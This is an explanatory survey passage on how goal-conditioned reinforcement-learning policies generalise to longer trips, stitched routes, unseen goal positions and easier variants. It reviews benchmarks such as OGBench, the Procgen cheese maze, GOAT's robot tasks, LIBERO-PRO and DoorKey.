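Reach = 1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + … = 1 + η / (1 − 2η), for η below 0.5

At η = 0.1 the reach is 1.125, barely more than that of a policy that fails at every goal beyond the mastered distance. At 0.5 and above the reach is infinite, because each doubling adds a range of distances twice as wide as the one before, which makes up for the lower success rate. A policy with infinite reach can still be unreliable. At η = 0.8, only 11 per cent of attempts would succeed after ten doublings.

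### Horizon generalisation in mazes and simulated robots

Myers and colleagues first tested the theory in a maze small enough to store a distance for every pair of squares. They recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps, which connected only 14 per cent of start-goal pairs. One policy used the average travel times from these walks as its distances. A second policy used distances that the researchers had adjusted to obey the triangle inequality, by repeatedly replacing each distance with the shortest total through any waypoint until nothing changed.

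With the corrected distances, the policy's horizon generalisation was nearly perfect. This confirms the theory but is not surprising, since the correction is very similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. As with the map-reading agent in an earlier section, a hand-written procedure found the route.

The researchers then trained neural networks in the same maze. Most used contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), in which a network learns to recognise which states came later in the same trajectory. Versions that measured the straight-line distance between two learned vectors had an η of about 0.5, while a version with no built-in distance measure did worse.

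The best result, an η of about 0.8, came from CMD-1, a related method. Its network obeys the triangle inequality whatever its weights are, so adding a waypoint never reduces the total distance. One of several ways to build such a network is to turn each state into a list of numbers and define the distance from one state to another as the largest increase in any of them.

To measure planning invariance, Myers and colleagues compared each policy's success on distant goals with and without halfway waypoints. The policies that gained least from waypoints also had the highest η, as the theory predicts. The random policy was the exception, because it gained nothing from waypoints but could not reliably reach nearby goals.

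The next test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. During training, its goals were at most 10 metres from the start, and the starting position varied. The researchers then tested it on more distant goals, comparing several versions of CRL with soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. How well the policies generalised depended on both the learning algorithm and the form of the network, but none generalised perfectly.

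They also tested a simulated humanoid and Ant in an S-shaped corridor, again after training on goals within 10 metres. They calculated η by comparing success at 5 and 10 metres, 15 and 30 metres, and 25 and 50 metres. CMD-1 generalised better than CRL in both environments. The comparison between 5 and 10 metres lies within the training range, so only the other two test extrapolation. η also needs to be read alongside the success rates, because a policy that reaches 4 per cent of goals at 25 metres and 3 per cent at 50 metres nearly always fails but has an η of 0.75.

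### Joining short trajectories into a long route

Stitching means combining parts of separate trajectories to solve a task that none of them solves alone. Suppose one recorded trajectory goes from A to B and another from B to C, but none goes from A to C. Whether an agent learns that it can get from A to C may depend on how it estimates values.

Suppose one training trajectory goes from A to B and another goes from B to C. Monte Carlo methods learn from what happened later in each trajectory, so they get no direct evidence that C can be reached from A. Temporal-difference (TD) methods update each state's value from the estimated value of the next state. The second trajectory shows that C can be reached from B, and the updates carry this information back along the first trajectory to A.

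This explanation assumes that both trajectories pass through exactly the same state B. A robot with many joints almost never reaches the same state twice, so the network also has to treat similar states as the same waypoint.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tests stitching in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. In the "stitch" datasets, no trajectory is longer than four maze cells, and a test route may require joining up to eight trajectories. The trajectories come from the same maze as the test, so the agent has to follow a long route through a familiar maze, much as in the theorem.

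The table gives average success rates over five test goals and eight training runs. AntMaze uses the four-legged robot, and PointMaze replaces it with a simple moving point. The giant maze is twice the size of the large one.

| Method | AntMaze, medium | AntMaze, large | AntMaze, giant | PointMaze, medium | PointMaze, large | PointMaze, giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | 53% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
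| QRL | 59% | 18% | 0% | 80% | 84% | 50% |
| GCIVL | 44% | 18% | 0% | 70% | 12% | 0% |
| HIQL | 94% | 67% | 2% | 74% | 13% | 0% |

GCIVL learns a value function with TD updates and trains a single policy from it. HIQL uses the same kind of value function but trains two policies, one to pick a nearby subgoal and one to move towards it. In the large AntMaze, using subgoals raised success from 18 to 67 per cent. Subgoals would not have helped a planning-invariant policy, so GCIVL's policy was evidently far from planning-invariant there. In PointMaze, subgoals made almost no difference on these datasets.

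HIQL failed in the giant AntMaze mainly because the trajectories it was trained on were short. When Park and colleagues trained it on long trajectories from the same maze, it succeeded in 65 per cent of attempts instead of 2 per cent.

QRL's 50 per cent in the giant PointMaze is good evidence for the quasimetric approach, because all the other methods scored zero there. But QRL also scored zero with the four-legged robot. Stitching was not its only problem there, because it scored only 14 per cent in the giant AntMaze even with long training trajectories. According to *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning*, QRL trains its policy on predictions from a learned model, and errors in these predictions build up over long trips. That paper proposes short hops between safe points instead.

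A later method, MQE, also learns a quasimetric. It fits each distance to the cost of several recorded steps plus the estimated distance remaining after them, so a long route requires chaining fewer estimates. In *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the training trajectories were always 4 metres long, while the test mazes grew. Of the four methods compared, which included CRL and HIQL, only MQE ever succeeded in the largest, "colossal" mazes.

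Any success at all is a low bar, but the other methods did not meet it. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) cautions that MQE typically makes stronger assumptions about the structure of the values than ordinary TD methods, and can perform worse when those assumptions are wrong.

### Is temporal-difference learning necessary for stitching?

Park and colleagues concluded that methods such as HIQL, which estimate the value of the best possible behaviour, stitch better than CRL, a Monte Carlo method. In the large AntMaze with camera images, for instance, CRL scored 84 per cent to HIQL's 53 after training on long trajectories, but only 11 per cent to HIQL's 28 after training on short ones.

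*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) examines this more closely in a grid world where an agent carries boxes to target squares. Unlike in Sokoban, the agent cannot get stuck, because there are no walls and it can pick boxes up. The agents learned by acting in the environment, not from a fixed dataset.

One test, Quarters, divides a 6×6 grid into four. In training, all the boxes start in one quarter and must be moved to a neighbouring one. In the test, they must be moved to the diagonally opposite quarter, which the agent could do by combining two practised moves. With one box, the TD method, a deep Q-network (DQN), succeeded almost every time, while CRL and another Monte Carlo method did much worse than in training. With more boxes, only DQN still had some success, and its success rate fell to zero with four.

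The theorem helps explain this failure. With several boxes, the agent can move one to the diagonal quarter while the others are still where they started, an arrangement that never occurred in training. The first step of the proof then no longer holds, because the agent has left the states seen in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test "open" if efficient solutions are likely to leave those states, and "closed" if every solution can stay within them. In an open test, the agent may fail because it handles unfamiliar inputs badly rather than because it cannot stitch.

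The other test, Few-to-Many, is closed. It uses a 5×5 grid with three boxes. In training, one box always starts on its target, so the agent moves only two, but in the test it has to move all three. The Monte Carlo methods also transferred well, except for a Monte Carlo version of DQN that probably explored too little. The TD version of DQN did almost as well in the test as in training.

Enlarging the value network from two layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024 narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both TD and Monte Carlo methods. Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that network size matters more than the choice between the two. However, they tested the larger networks only in Few-to-Many, so it is unknown whether a larger network would close the gap in Quarters, where TD learning had a clear advantage. The results show that TD learning is not always necessary for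 stitching, though it may still be useful.

In the same experiments, a quasimetric network did worse than the ordinary CRL network. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that a network designed for asymmetric distances adds needless complexity in their grid, where every trip takes equally long in both directions. This can't be the whole explanation, because moves in Myers and colleagues' maze were also reversible and CMD-1 did best there. The benefit of a quasimetric network seems to depend on the task.

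### Moving the start further from the goal

Another way to test the effect of distance is to keep the map and goal fixed and move the start further away. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra did this in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026), using agents that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action.

The researchers used environments with four connected rooms in MiniGrid and in MiniWorld, its three-dimensional counterpart. In training, the goal was always in the centre of the top-right room, and the agent started in random positions. The model learned to predict the agent's coordinates and what the agent would see. Because the reward depended only on the coordinates, the researchers could then specify a new goal in the bottom-left room without further training. The agent planned its route with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries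 out possible sequences of actions in the model. It could expand the search tree up to 256 times per step.

The table gives success rates for models that received the correct coordinates throughout training. Each figure comes from nine episodes, so one episode changes it by 11 percentage points.

| Environment | Nearest start | Middle start | Furthest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, 3×3 rooms | 100% | 100% | 100% |
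| MiniGrid, 5×5 rooms | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| MiniWorld, large steps | 78% | 100% | 67% |
| MiniWorld, small steps | 89% | 11% | 0% |

In the larger MiniGrid, planning worked from the middle start but mostly failed from the furthest. The two successful attempts from the furthest start took an average of 33 more steps than necessary.

The two MiniWorld versions help separate the effect of distance from the effect of the number of actions. In the second version, each forward move covers half the distance and each turn half the angle, so the same trip takes about twice as many actions. Success from the middle start fell from 100 per cent in the first version to 11 per cent in the second. The size of the goal area also differs between the versions, so the comparison is not exact.

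These failures could come from errors in the world model or from the search. To find out which, Tamassia and colleagues gave the same search a perfect simulator. Over all the tests, including some in Sokoban, the success rate was 79.3 per cent with the simulator and 75.6 per cent with the learned model, so most of the failures would have happened even with perfect predictions. With three possible actions, there are 243 sequences of five actions, so a budget of 256 soon becomes too small to cover every option. The search also had no estimate of which direction was promising until it found the goal.

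A further experiment supports this explanation. Tamassia and colleagues trained a new policy for the new goal entirely inside the learned model. This is additional learning, so it isn't a zero-shot test. But the new policies quickly learned to reach the goal from random starts in all four of these environments, including the MiniWorld version where planning had failed completely from the furthest start. The model therefore seems to have contained enough information for long trips, even though the search could not find them within its budget.

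## What happens when goals appear where they never did in training?

The proof in the previous section requires a policy that already makes short trips correctly from every state. A goal in a region that training left out can break this condition, even if it is no further away than the training goals. Policies usually succeed less often on such goals. When they fail, they either act incompetently in the new region or move as skilfully as before to where the goal was during training.

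How far success rates drop depends on the training method and on how varied the training goals were. On one robotic benchmark, the best method succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts within the training range and 71 per cent outside it. Robot policies that learned by imitation have done much worse. Some score over 90 per cent on a standard benchmark but close to zero when the objects start in new positions.

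### The cheese in the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on Procgen's maze game, in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. They put the cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze, then tested the agents with the cheese in random places. The agents ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

In training, going to the corner and going to the cheese earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour learning one rule over the other. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but pursues a goal other than the one training rewarded.

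Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a square region in that corner, from 1 to 16 squares wide. The wider the region, the more often the agents found cheese in random places, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because an agent that simply heads for the corner can miss the cheese in a wide region.

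The width of the region is a rough measure of how varied the cheese's positions were, because the mazes differ in size. In the largest mazes, which fill a 25×25 grid, a 5×5 region covers 4 per cent of the squares and a 16×16 region covers 41 per cent. In a 13×13 maze, the 5×5 region covers 15 per cent and the 16×16 region is larger than the whole maze, so agents trained with the widest region also practised in smaller mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

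### How often did the agent choose the corner?

An agent that ignores the cheese may still reach it by accident if the cheese is on the way to the corner. To tell which one the agent is seeking, we need mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. In the example below, S is the start, C is the cheese, T is the corner where the cheese was during training, and D is the square where the agent must choose.

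```
. . . . T
. # # # #
D . . C #
. # # # #
S . . . .
```

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the agent from the 5×5 training region in 5,239 mazes of this kind, all with the cheese outside that region. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. In the other 28.6 per cent, it reached either the corner or neither. So a training region covering 4 per cent of a large maze was enough for the agent to find the cheese in most of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

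The agent's choice between the cheese and the corner depended on distance. Mini and colleagues predicted it with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three measurements: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and path distances to the cheese from D, the square where the two routes split. The straight-line distance from D helped predict the choice even after they accounted for path distance, although the agent cannot walk through walls. The agent sees the whole maze as an image, and it seems to respond to cheese that looks close.

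Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the agent's network, whose activity marked where the cheese was. When they replaced that activity with activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at D changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing just one of 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards a different part of the maze. The agent's trips to the corner therefore don't show that it failed to detect the cheese.

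### Losing the skill or pursuing the wrong target

A low success rate alone does not show whether an agent has lost its skill. In the maze above, an agent that walks back and forth beside D and an agent that walks straight to T both score zero, but only the second can still find its way through a maze.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to tell goal misgeneralisation from other failures, by comparing how probable a path is under two explanations. In the first, an agent heads for some square, with occasional random moves. In the second, a simple device reacts in a fixed way to whatever is directly in front of it. The probability is averaged over all possible squares in the first case and over all such devices in the second. If the reward is low but the first explanation makes the path more probable, the policy counts as misgeneralising its goal.

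The test used scripted paths in a 20×20 grid. The middle columns of the table give the negative logarithm of the path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Heading for a square | Simple device | Probability that the path is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
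| Wanders at random from a new start | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method distinguishes the wandering path from the others, but these paths were designed to be clear examples. Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. A simpler check is to record where the agent ends up, as well as whether it succeeds.

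An agent's final position may not show exactly which wrong goal it learned. In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. They then made the wall passable. The agent went through it in all 114 attempts in which it reached the wall, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to go to the wall. But the agent's network for estimating future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different rule from the part that chooses actions.

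Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents pursue it much more reliably in the test, and randomising its position in more levels helped further.

A training program can also search for such levels itself. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this in a similar maze of fixed size, selecting levels by regret as in unsupervised environment design. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so this method should favour those mazes even if they are rare.

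### Robot goals on the other side of the table

*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark of 26 robot tasks in nine groups. Most are versions of the Fetch robot-arm tasks from the first section, and one group uses a simulated hand. Nine tasks stay within the training range and 17 go outside it.

Like OGBench in the previous section, the benchmark tests offline learning from recorded trajectories. In the left-right pushing tasks, every recorded trajectory starts with the block on the right side of the table and keeps it there. The test covers all four combinations of starting side and goal side. For each task, Yang and colleagues measured success on 200 random goals and averaged the results over five training runs.

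Left-right tests help separate the effect of a new goal location from that of a greater distance, because a goal on the left can be as close to the block as the training goals were. The four combinations of start side and goal side also separate the effect of a new goal from that of a new start. In four of the 17 tasks outside the training range, the goal is on the familiar side and only the object's start is new.

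### What hindsight relabelling can and cannot add

Most methods in the benchmark use hindsight relabelling, which treats a state that the agent reached as if it had been the goal. Suppose the target is 20 centimetres to the right and the block stops after 8. The attempt earned no reward, but it is a perfect example of how to push a block 8 centimetres. Relabelling replaces the original goal g with

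g′ = φ(sᵢ), for some later step i ≥ t,

where φ extracts the block's position from the state, and then recalculates the rewards for the new goal. One trajectory can provide many examples in this way, and failed attempts become useful.

Relabelling takes its new goals only from positions the block reached. If the block never left the right side, relabelling cannot create an example with a goal on the left, so any success there must come from the network generalising what it learned on the right.

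Yang and colleagues give the example of a point that moves on a plane towards a goal. The best policy depends only on the difference between the goal's coordinates and the point's. A network can reach goals anywhere if it learns to use this difference, but not if it learns a separate response to each familiar goal. The training goals lay mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, and the test goals lay all around that circle and another of radius 20. Plain imitation generalised well from clean expert data, but with noisy data it learned the noise and failed. An agent trained on the clean data with a method that deliberately gives low values to unfamiliar actions stayed in the upper half.

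### How GOAT weights its examples

Yang and colleagues' method, GOAT, imitates recorded actions but gives some examples more weight than others. After relabelling, it trains the policy to maximise the average of w × log π(a | s, g′), with the weight

w = u(s, g′) × exp(β A(s, a, g′)) × 1[A(s, a, g′) ≥ c].

A is the advantage, which estimates how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. At β = 1, the factor is 1.65 for an action with an advantage of 0.5 and 0.61 for one with an advantage of −0.5. The last term removes actions whose advantage is below the threshold c.

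An earlier method, WGCSL, used relabelling and both advantage terms. GOAT adds a weight, u, which is larger when several value networks' estimates for a state and goal differ more. Large differences often mean that the data contain few similar examples, so u gives rare examples more weight. In practice, it also gave more weight to goals far from the current position. GOAT averages the same networks' outputs to estimate the advantage, and one version trains the networks with expectile regression, a more conservative method.

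Yang and colleagues derive the weighting from an upper limit on the policy's shortfall from an expert:

Shortfall ≤ 2R_max/(1 − γ)² × (imitation error + gap between the imitated policy and the expert + distribution shift + sampling error)

Distribution shift measures how much the test starts and goals differ from the training ones, on a scale from 0 to 2. Spreading the training weight evenly over all combinations of state and goal provably minimises the worst possible shift, which is the purpose of u. However, the limit on a policy's shortfall guarantees nothing in the left-right tests. If training and test goals lie on opposite sides, the shift is 2. With a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is then at least 40,000, although no policy can fall short by more than 100. Weighting also can't give the left side any weight if the data contain no examples there.

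### Success inside and outside the training range

| Method | How it learns | Inside | Outside | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT with expectile regression | Weighted imitation | 91.2% | 70.9% | 78% |
| GOAT | Weighted imitation | 90.3% | 67.9% | 75% |
| WGCSL | Weighted imitation | 88.1% | 62.1% | 70% |
| GoFAR | Weighted imitation | 83.3% | 40.5% | 49% |
| CQL with relabelling | Low values for unfamiliar actions | 68.7% | 46.5% | 68% |
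| MSG with relabelling | Several cautious value networks | 68.5% | 43.1% | 63% |
| GCSL | Imitation with relabelling | 62.3% | 28.8% | 46% |
| Behavioural cloning | Plain imitation | 59.5% | 21.7% | 36% |
| DDPG with relabelling | Standard value learning | 44.6% | 23.7% | 53% |

Every method did worse outside the training range, and methods that scored similarly inside it could differ greatly outside it. GoFAR trailed WGCSL by 5 percentage points inside the range and by 22 outside it.

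Most of the improvement over plain imitation came from techniques that predate GOAT. Relabelling raised the success rate on goals outside the training range from 21.7 to 28.8 per cent, and weighting by advantage added another 24.3 percentage points. GOAT's uncertainty weight added 4.5 points, and its expectile regression added 3.

Yang and colleagues suggest that pessimism, meaning assigning low values to unfamiliar actions, prevents methods such as CQL from generalising. The averages support this only weakly. CQL kept 68 per cent of its score outside the training range, almost the same share as WGCSL, so most of the gap between the two methods already existed on familiar tasks. In the left-right picking tasks, CQL scored 92 per cent in the training arrangement and 82 per cent with the goal on the other side.

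The next table compares GOAT (with expectile regression) and plain imitation on the left-right tasks. The first column of results is for the arrangement used in training.

| Task and method | Right to right | Right to left | Left to right | Left to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, GOAT | 96.2% | 75.6% | 78.8% | 75.6% |
| Push, plain imitation | 78.9% | 25.6% | 33.5% | 20.9% |
| Pick up, GOAT | 96.5% | 87.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
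| Pick up, plain imitation | 52.9% | 5.6% | 37.2% | 3.3% |
| Slide, GOAT | 82.0% | 45.1% | 79.6% | 52.5% |
| Slide, plain imitation | 60.3% | 15.7% | 41.8% | 33.7% |

In the sliding task, GOAT's success rate fell by 37 points when the goal was moved to the left, but by only 2 when the puck's starting position was moved. In the pushing task, the two changes lowered it by about the same amount. An average over all three new arrangements would hide this difference. The success rates also do not show whether the arm pushed the block to a familiar place or failed to push it at all.

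Reaching was much easier. GOAT reached 99.9 per cent of the goals on the new side, compared with 30.4 per cent for plain imitation. The hardest goals were both in a new region and farther away. In sliding, the success rate fell from 77.4 per cent on near goals to 25.1 per cent on far ones.

### Planning with a learned model

How a block moves after a push doesn't depend on where the robot wants it to go. Like the world model in the previous section, a dynamics model predicts such movements, so it might help an agent reach goals that never appeared in its recorded trajectories. *GOPlan* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses several dynamics models, each trained to predict the change in state that follows an action.

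GOPlan first trains a policy to produce actions similar to the better ones in the data. It then plans each action as follows:

1. The policy proposes several first actions, and a model predicts the state after each one.
2. From each predicted state, the policy and the models generate a number of imagined trajectories of fixed length.
3. The planner scores each first action by the average reward of its imagined trajectories, and outputs a weighted average of the first actions that favours the higher scores.

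GOPlan plans towards later states in the same recorded trajectory and towards states in other trajectories. It trains the policy further on the imagined trajectories that reach their goals or improve on the recorded ones. These can include routes that no recorded trajectory contains.

The models can be wrong in unfamiliar states too, so GOPlan measures how much their predictions disagree and discards an imagined trajectory if they disagree too much at any step. This makes the examples more reliable but limits how far they can extend beyond the data. The planner also gets no guidance if none of its imagined trajectories reaches the goal, because every first action then scores zero.

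Wang and colleagues report that GOPlan outperformed the other algorithms by a substantial margin on goals outside the training data, and also when the dataset was small.

### Robot policies that replay their training

More recent tests use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. On the LIBERO table-top tasks, these models often succeed in more than 90 per cent of attempts. But the standard test repeats the training tasks with almost the same starting positions, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LIBERO-PRO*.

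LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task. Moving the objects reduced success to near zero in most cases. The best result they highlighted was 38 per cent, by π0.5 in the suite with varied goals, where the other two models scored zero.

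OpenVLA and π0 failed completely when an object was moved more than about 0.2 units, and π0.5 did so beyond about 0.4. The arm tended to reach for where the object had been in training. It made the same grasping movement when Zhou and colleagues removed the object, and it followed almost the same path when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

The arm's behaviour resembles the mouse going to the corner, but the mouse found its way there through new mazes, whereas the arm may be repeating a memorised movement. These models, like most policies tested on LIBERO, learned by imitating demonstrations, so their collapse is evidence about imitation from narrow data. Policies trained by reinforcement learning might behave differently.

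Averaging over several kinds of change can hide a policy's failure on new positions. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the official protocol and averages scores over changes in object, position, wording and task. A policy that scored 95 per cent on object and wording but zero on position and task would still average 47.5 per cent.

A policy can still perform well when the layout changes. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 82.1 per cent success under the layout changes in another benchmark, LIBERO-plus. Its policy expresses movements relative to a local frame that depends on what the robot observes, instead of the room's fixed coordinates. The two benchmarks make different changes, so the result does not show that this policy would pass LIBERO-PRO's position test.

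### Are the rearranged tasks still solvable?

Rearranging objects can make a task harder as well as unfamiliar. In one LIBERO-PRO task, the robot has to push a plate to the front of a stove. The plate is in the open in the original layout, but in the new one there is a bowl in front of it and a box in its path. A policy that located the plate perfectly could still fail by pushing it in a straight line.

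*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that nearly all the rearranged tasks are solvable. In its system, a language model writes a program that controls the robot through ready-made functions for perception and movement. Using Claude Opus 5.5, the system averaged a 99 per cent success rate over 80 tasks with changed positions or goals. On the plate task, it succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts by first pushing the bowl and box out of the way. With the older Claude Opus 4.6, it never succeeded on that task.

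These scores are not zero-shot, because the language model debugged its program for each changed task on 15 layouts before the test on 50 others. *META-Robot* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also repairs its programs over repeated runs, and reached 95.8 per cent on changed tasks in LIBERO-PRO's spatial suite.

Lu and colleagues ran a stricter test on the suite of longer tasks. The system could use written advice from earlier work on 90 other tasks, but it had to write one program per new task without debugging. It succeeded in 23 per cent of attempts with changed positions, still better than π0.5.

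Another approach is to vary the demonstrations. *RageVLA* (2026) moves every object to a random position and orientation, rewords the instructions and gives the policy the objects' positions as an extra input. The random placement and the position input depend on each other, because a policy doesn't need position information if the objects are always in the same place. As objects moved further from their original positions, this policy's success fell much more slowly than π0.5's. None of the new training layouts came from LIBERO-PRO, but they covered a much wider range of positions than the original demonstrations. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the policy interpolating between training positions instead of extrapolating beyond them.

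## Does training on the harder variant cover the easier one?

Most of the tests so far made the task harder or moved it somewhere new. A policy that can cross a large maze should also manage a small one, and transfer from hard to easy does often work. In DoorKey, an agent trained on the 8×8 grid scored 0.93 on the 5×5 grid, while an agent trained on the 5×5 grid scored only 0.29 on the 8×8.

Training on the harder variant can be relied on to cover the easier one only if the situations in the easier variant also occur in the harder one. A simulated robot trained in mazes did worse in open space than robots trained on any other kind of map, partly because it overshot its goal and then circled it.

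### When a hard level contains an easy one

A policy learning to walk along a corridor to a goal 10 squares away passes through positions 9 squares from the goal, then 8, and so on down to 1. Each of these positions could be the start of a shorter trip, so practice on the long trip includes practice on the short ones.

A policy that is optimal from its starting state is also optimal from every state it reaches, because doing better from any of those states would raise its total return. If an easy level is a hard level started from one of those states, the hard level's optimal policy must solve it too.

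This guarantee covers only the states that the policy visits. A policy that always approaches the goal from the left gets no practice on the right, however long its trips are. Memory is a further complication, because a policy that reaches the last stretch of a maze after 50 steps has an internal state that reflects those steps, whereas a policy that starts there has a blank memory.

Many small levels are not part of a larger one in this sense. The walls of a 5×5 room are closer together than those of an 8×8 room, so some views in it may be new to the policy. Success then depends on whether the network responds to these views as it does to similar ones from training.

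### Steady and drifting noise in an optical system

*An Optical Control Environment for Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Abuduweili and Liu, 2022) reports a case where the expectation held. Its simulator models optical pulse stacking, which delays some laser pulses so that they overlap with later ones and combine into one stronger pulse. A system with N adjustable delays combines 2ᴺ pulses, and the main experiments use five delays and 32 pulses.

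The agent observes the combined pulse and adjusts the delays to maximise its energy. Vibration and temperature changes disturb them as well:

next delay = current delay + agent's adjustment + noise

The simulator has three modes. The last column gives the average normalised pulse energy for agents trained with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and tested in the same mode they were trained in.

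| Mode | Starting delays | Average noise | Energy, TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Near the best setting | Constant | 0.957 |
| Medium | Random | Constant | 0.929 |
| Hard | Random | Drifts slowly | 0.849 |

Policies trained in the hard mode also reached high energy in the medium and easy modes. Policies trained in an easier mode did worse when moved to a harder one. Abuduweili and Liu conclude that training with more noise and uncertainty better prepares policies for real equipment.

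The successful transfer from hard to easy fits the reasoning above. To do well from a random start, a policy has to bring the delays close to the best setting, which is where easy episodes begin. The drift is also slow enough that the average noise stays almost constant within an episode, though it can differ between episodes. A hard episode is therefore much like a medium episode with its own noise level.

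The failure in the other direction, from medium to hard, is less clear. Even agents trained in the hard mode get less energy there than medium-trained agents get in the medium mode, so some drop would occur however the agents were trained. It is more useful to compare the two kinds of agent in the hard mode, but Abuduweili and Liu show the transfer results as graphs and do not give a figure for the gap.

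An agent that covers the easy mode is also not necessarily the best choice for it. A conventional controller that needs no training reached 0.991 in the easy mode, more than any of the reinforcement-learning agents. The controller makes small random changes to the delays and follows those that increase the energy. From random starts it often got stuck at a poor setting, and it scored 0.618 in the medium mode and 0.513 in the hard one.

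### DoorKey in both directions

The DoorKey scores at the start of this section come from *Flexible Attention-Based Multi-Policy Fusion for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chiu, Tuan and colleagues, 2022), which compares plain reinforcement learning with methods that also use hand-written programs, such as "if a key is in view, move towards it". None of the programs can finish a task alone.

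Their own method, KIAN, mixes the programs with a learned policy:

π(a | s) = w₀ π₀(a | s) + w₁ π₁(a | s) + … + wₙ πₙ(a | s)

Here π₀ is the learned policy and the others are the programs. The weights sum to 1 and change with the state, so a program can have a large influence when its suggested actions are useful and little otherwise. RL+BC instead trains the agent partly to imitate the programs. KoGuN gives the programs' suggested actions to the network as extra input. A2T, like KIAN, learns weights for the programs, but with a less flexible network.

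All the agents have a 5×5 first-person view.

| Method | Trained on 5×5, tested on 8×8 | Trained on 8×8, tested on 5×5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| RL+BC | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| KoGuN | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| A2T | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| KIAN | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The methods' scores differ widely on the larger grid but hardly at all on the smaller one. Chiu and colleagues do not label the unit of these scores, but they are probably MiniGrid returns, which stay below 1 even for a perfect agent. An agent that always succeeds and has an average return of 0.93 uses less than 8 per cent of the allowed steps on average, so the smaller grid seems too easy to separate the methods.

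An agent trained on the larger grid has to learn to search for the key and the door, which an agent trained only on the smaller grid has little reason to do. Once the agent is close to them, its view is often similar to one in the smaller grid.

### When the easier task is a different task

Chiu and colleagues also tested Fetch robot arms on tasks that seem simpler than the training task. These results are much less favourable.

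| Trained on | Tested on | Plain reinforcement learning | KIAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing a box | Reaching | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Picking up and placing a box | Pushing | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Pushing | Reaching | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Sliding | Pushing | 0.09 | 0.13 |

An arm trained to push scored only 0.16 on reaching, which looks like the easiest of the four tasks. Pushing never requires the arm to raise the gripper to a target in the air. Picking up and placing includes raised targets, which may be why it prepares the arm better for reaching.

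These tests change the kind of task as well as its difficulty, and Chiu and colleagues say that pushing, sliding and picking up are not straightforward to rank by difficulty. The results for plain reinforcement learning may also contain a copying error. They are identical to those for RL+BC in all four of these tests, but the two methods' scores differ when the goals are further away.

### Few studies test the easy direction

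Chiu and colleagues' comparison may be the only published test of transfer between DoorKey sizes in both directions. Grid-world studies usually train agents on small levels and test them on larger ones. For example, *InfoBot* (2019) trains agents in MiniGrid levels with two rooms and tests them in levels with 10 or 12. *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) trains on the 8×8 DoorKey and tests on the 16×16, to find out whether a new kind of memory retains information for longer. Neither experiment includes the reverse test.

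Other studies train agents at several sizes but test each agent only at its own size. The main zero-shot results in *Kinetix* (2024), a benchmark of simulated physics puzzles, cover agents trained on small, medium and large levels. The small-level agents solved most of their held-out levels, while the large-level agents improved slowly and unevenly. These results do not show whether an agent trained on the large levels could solve the small ones.

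*AMaze* (2024), a maze generator, is a rare exception. Its evaluation tests whether an agent can solve any maze of a given complexity "or lower", using 18 mazes that include the simplest, the median and the most complex from large random samples.

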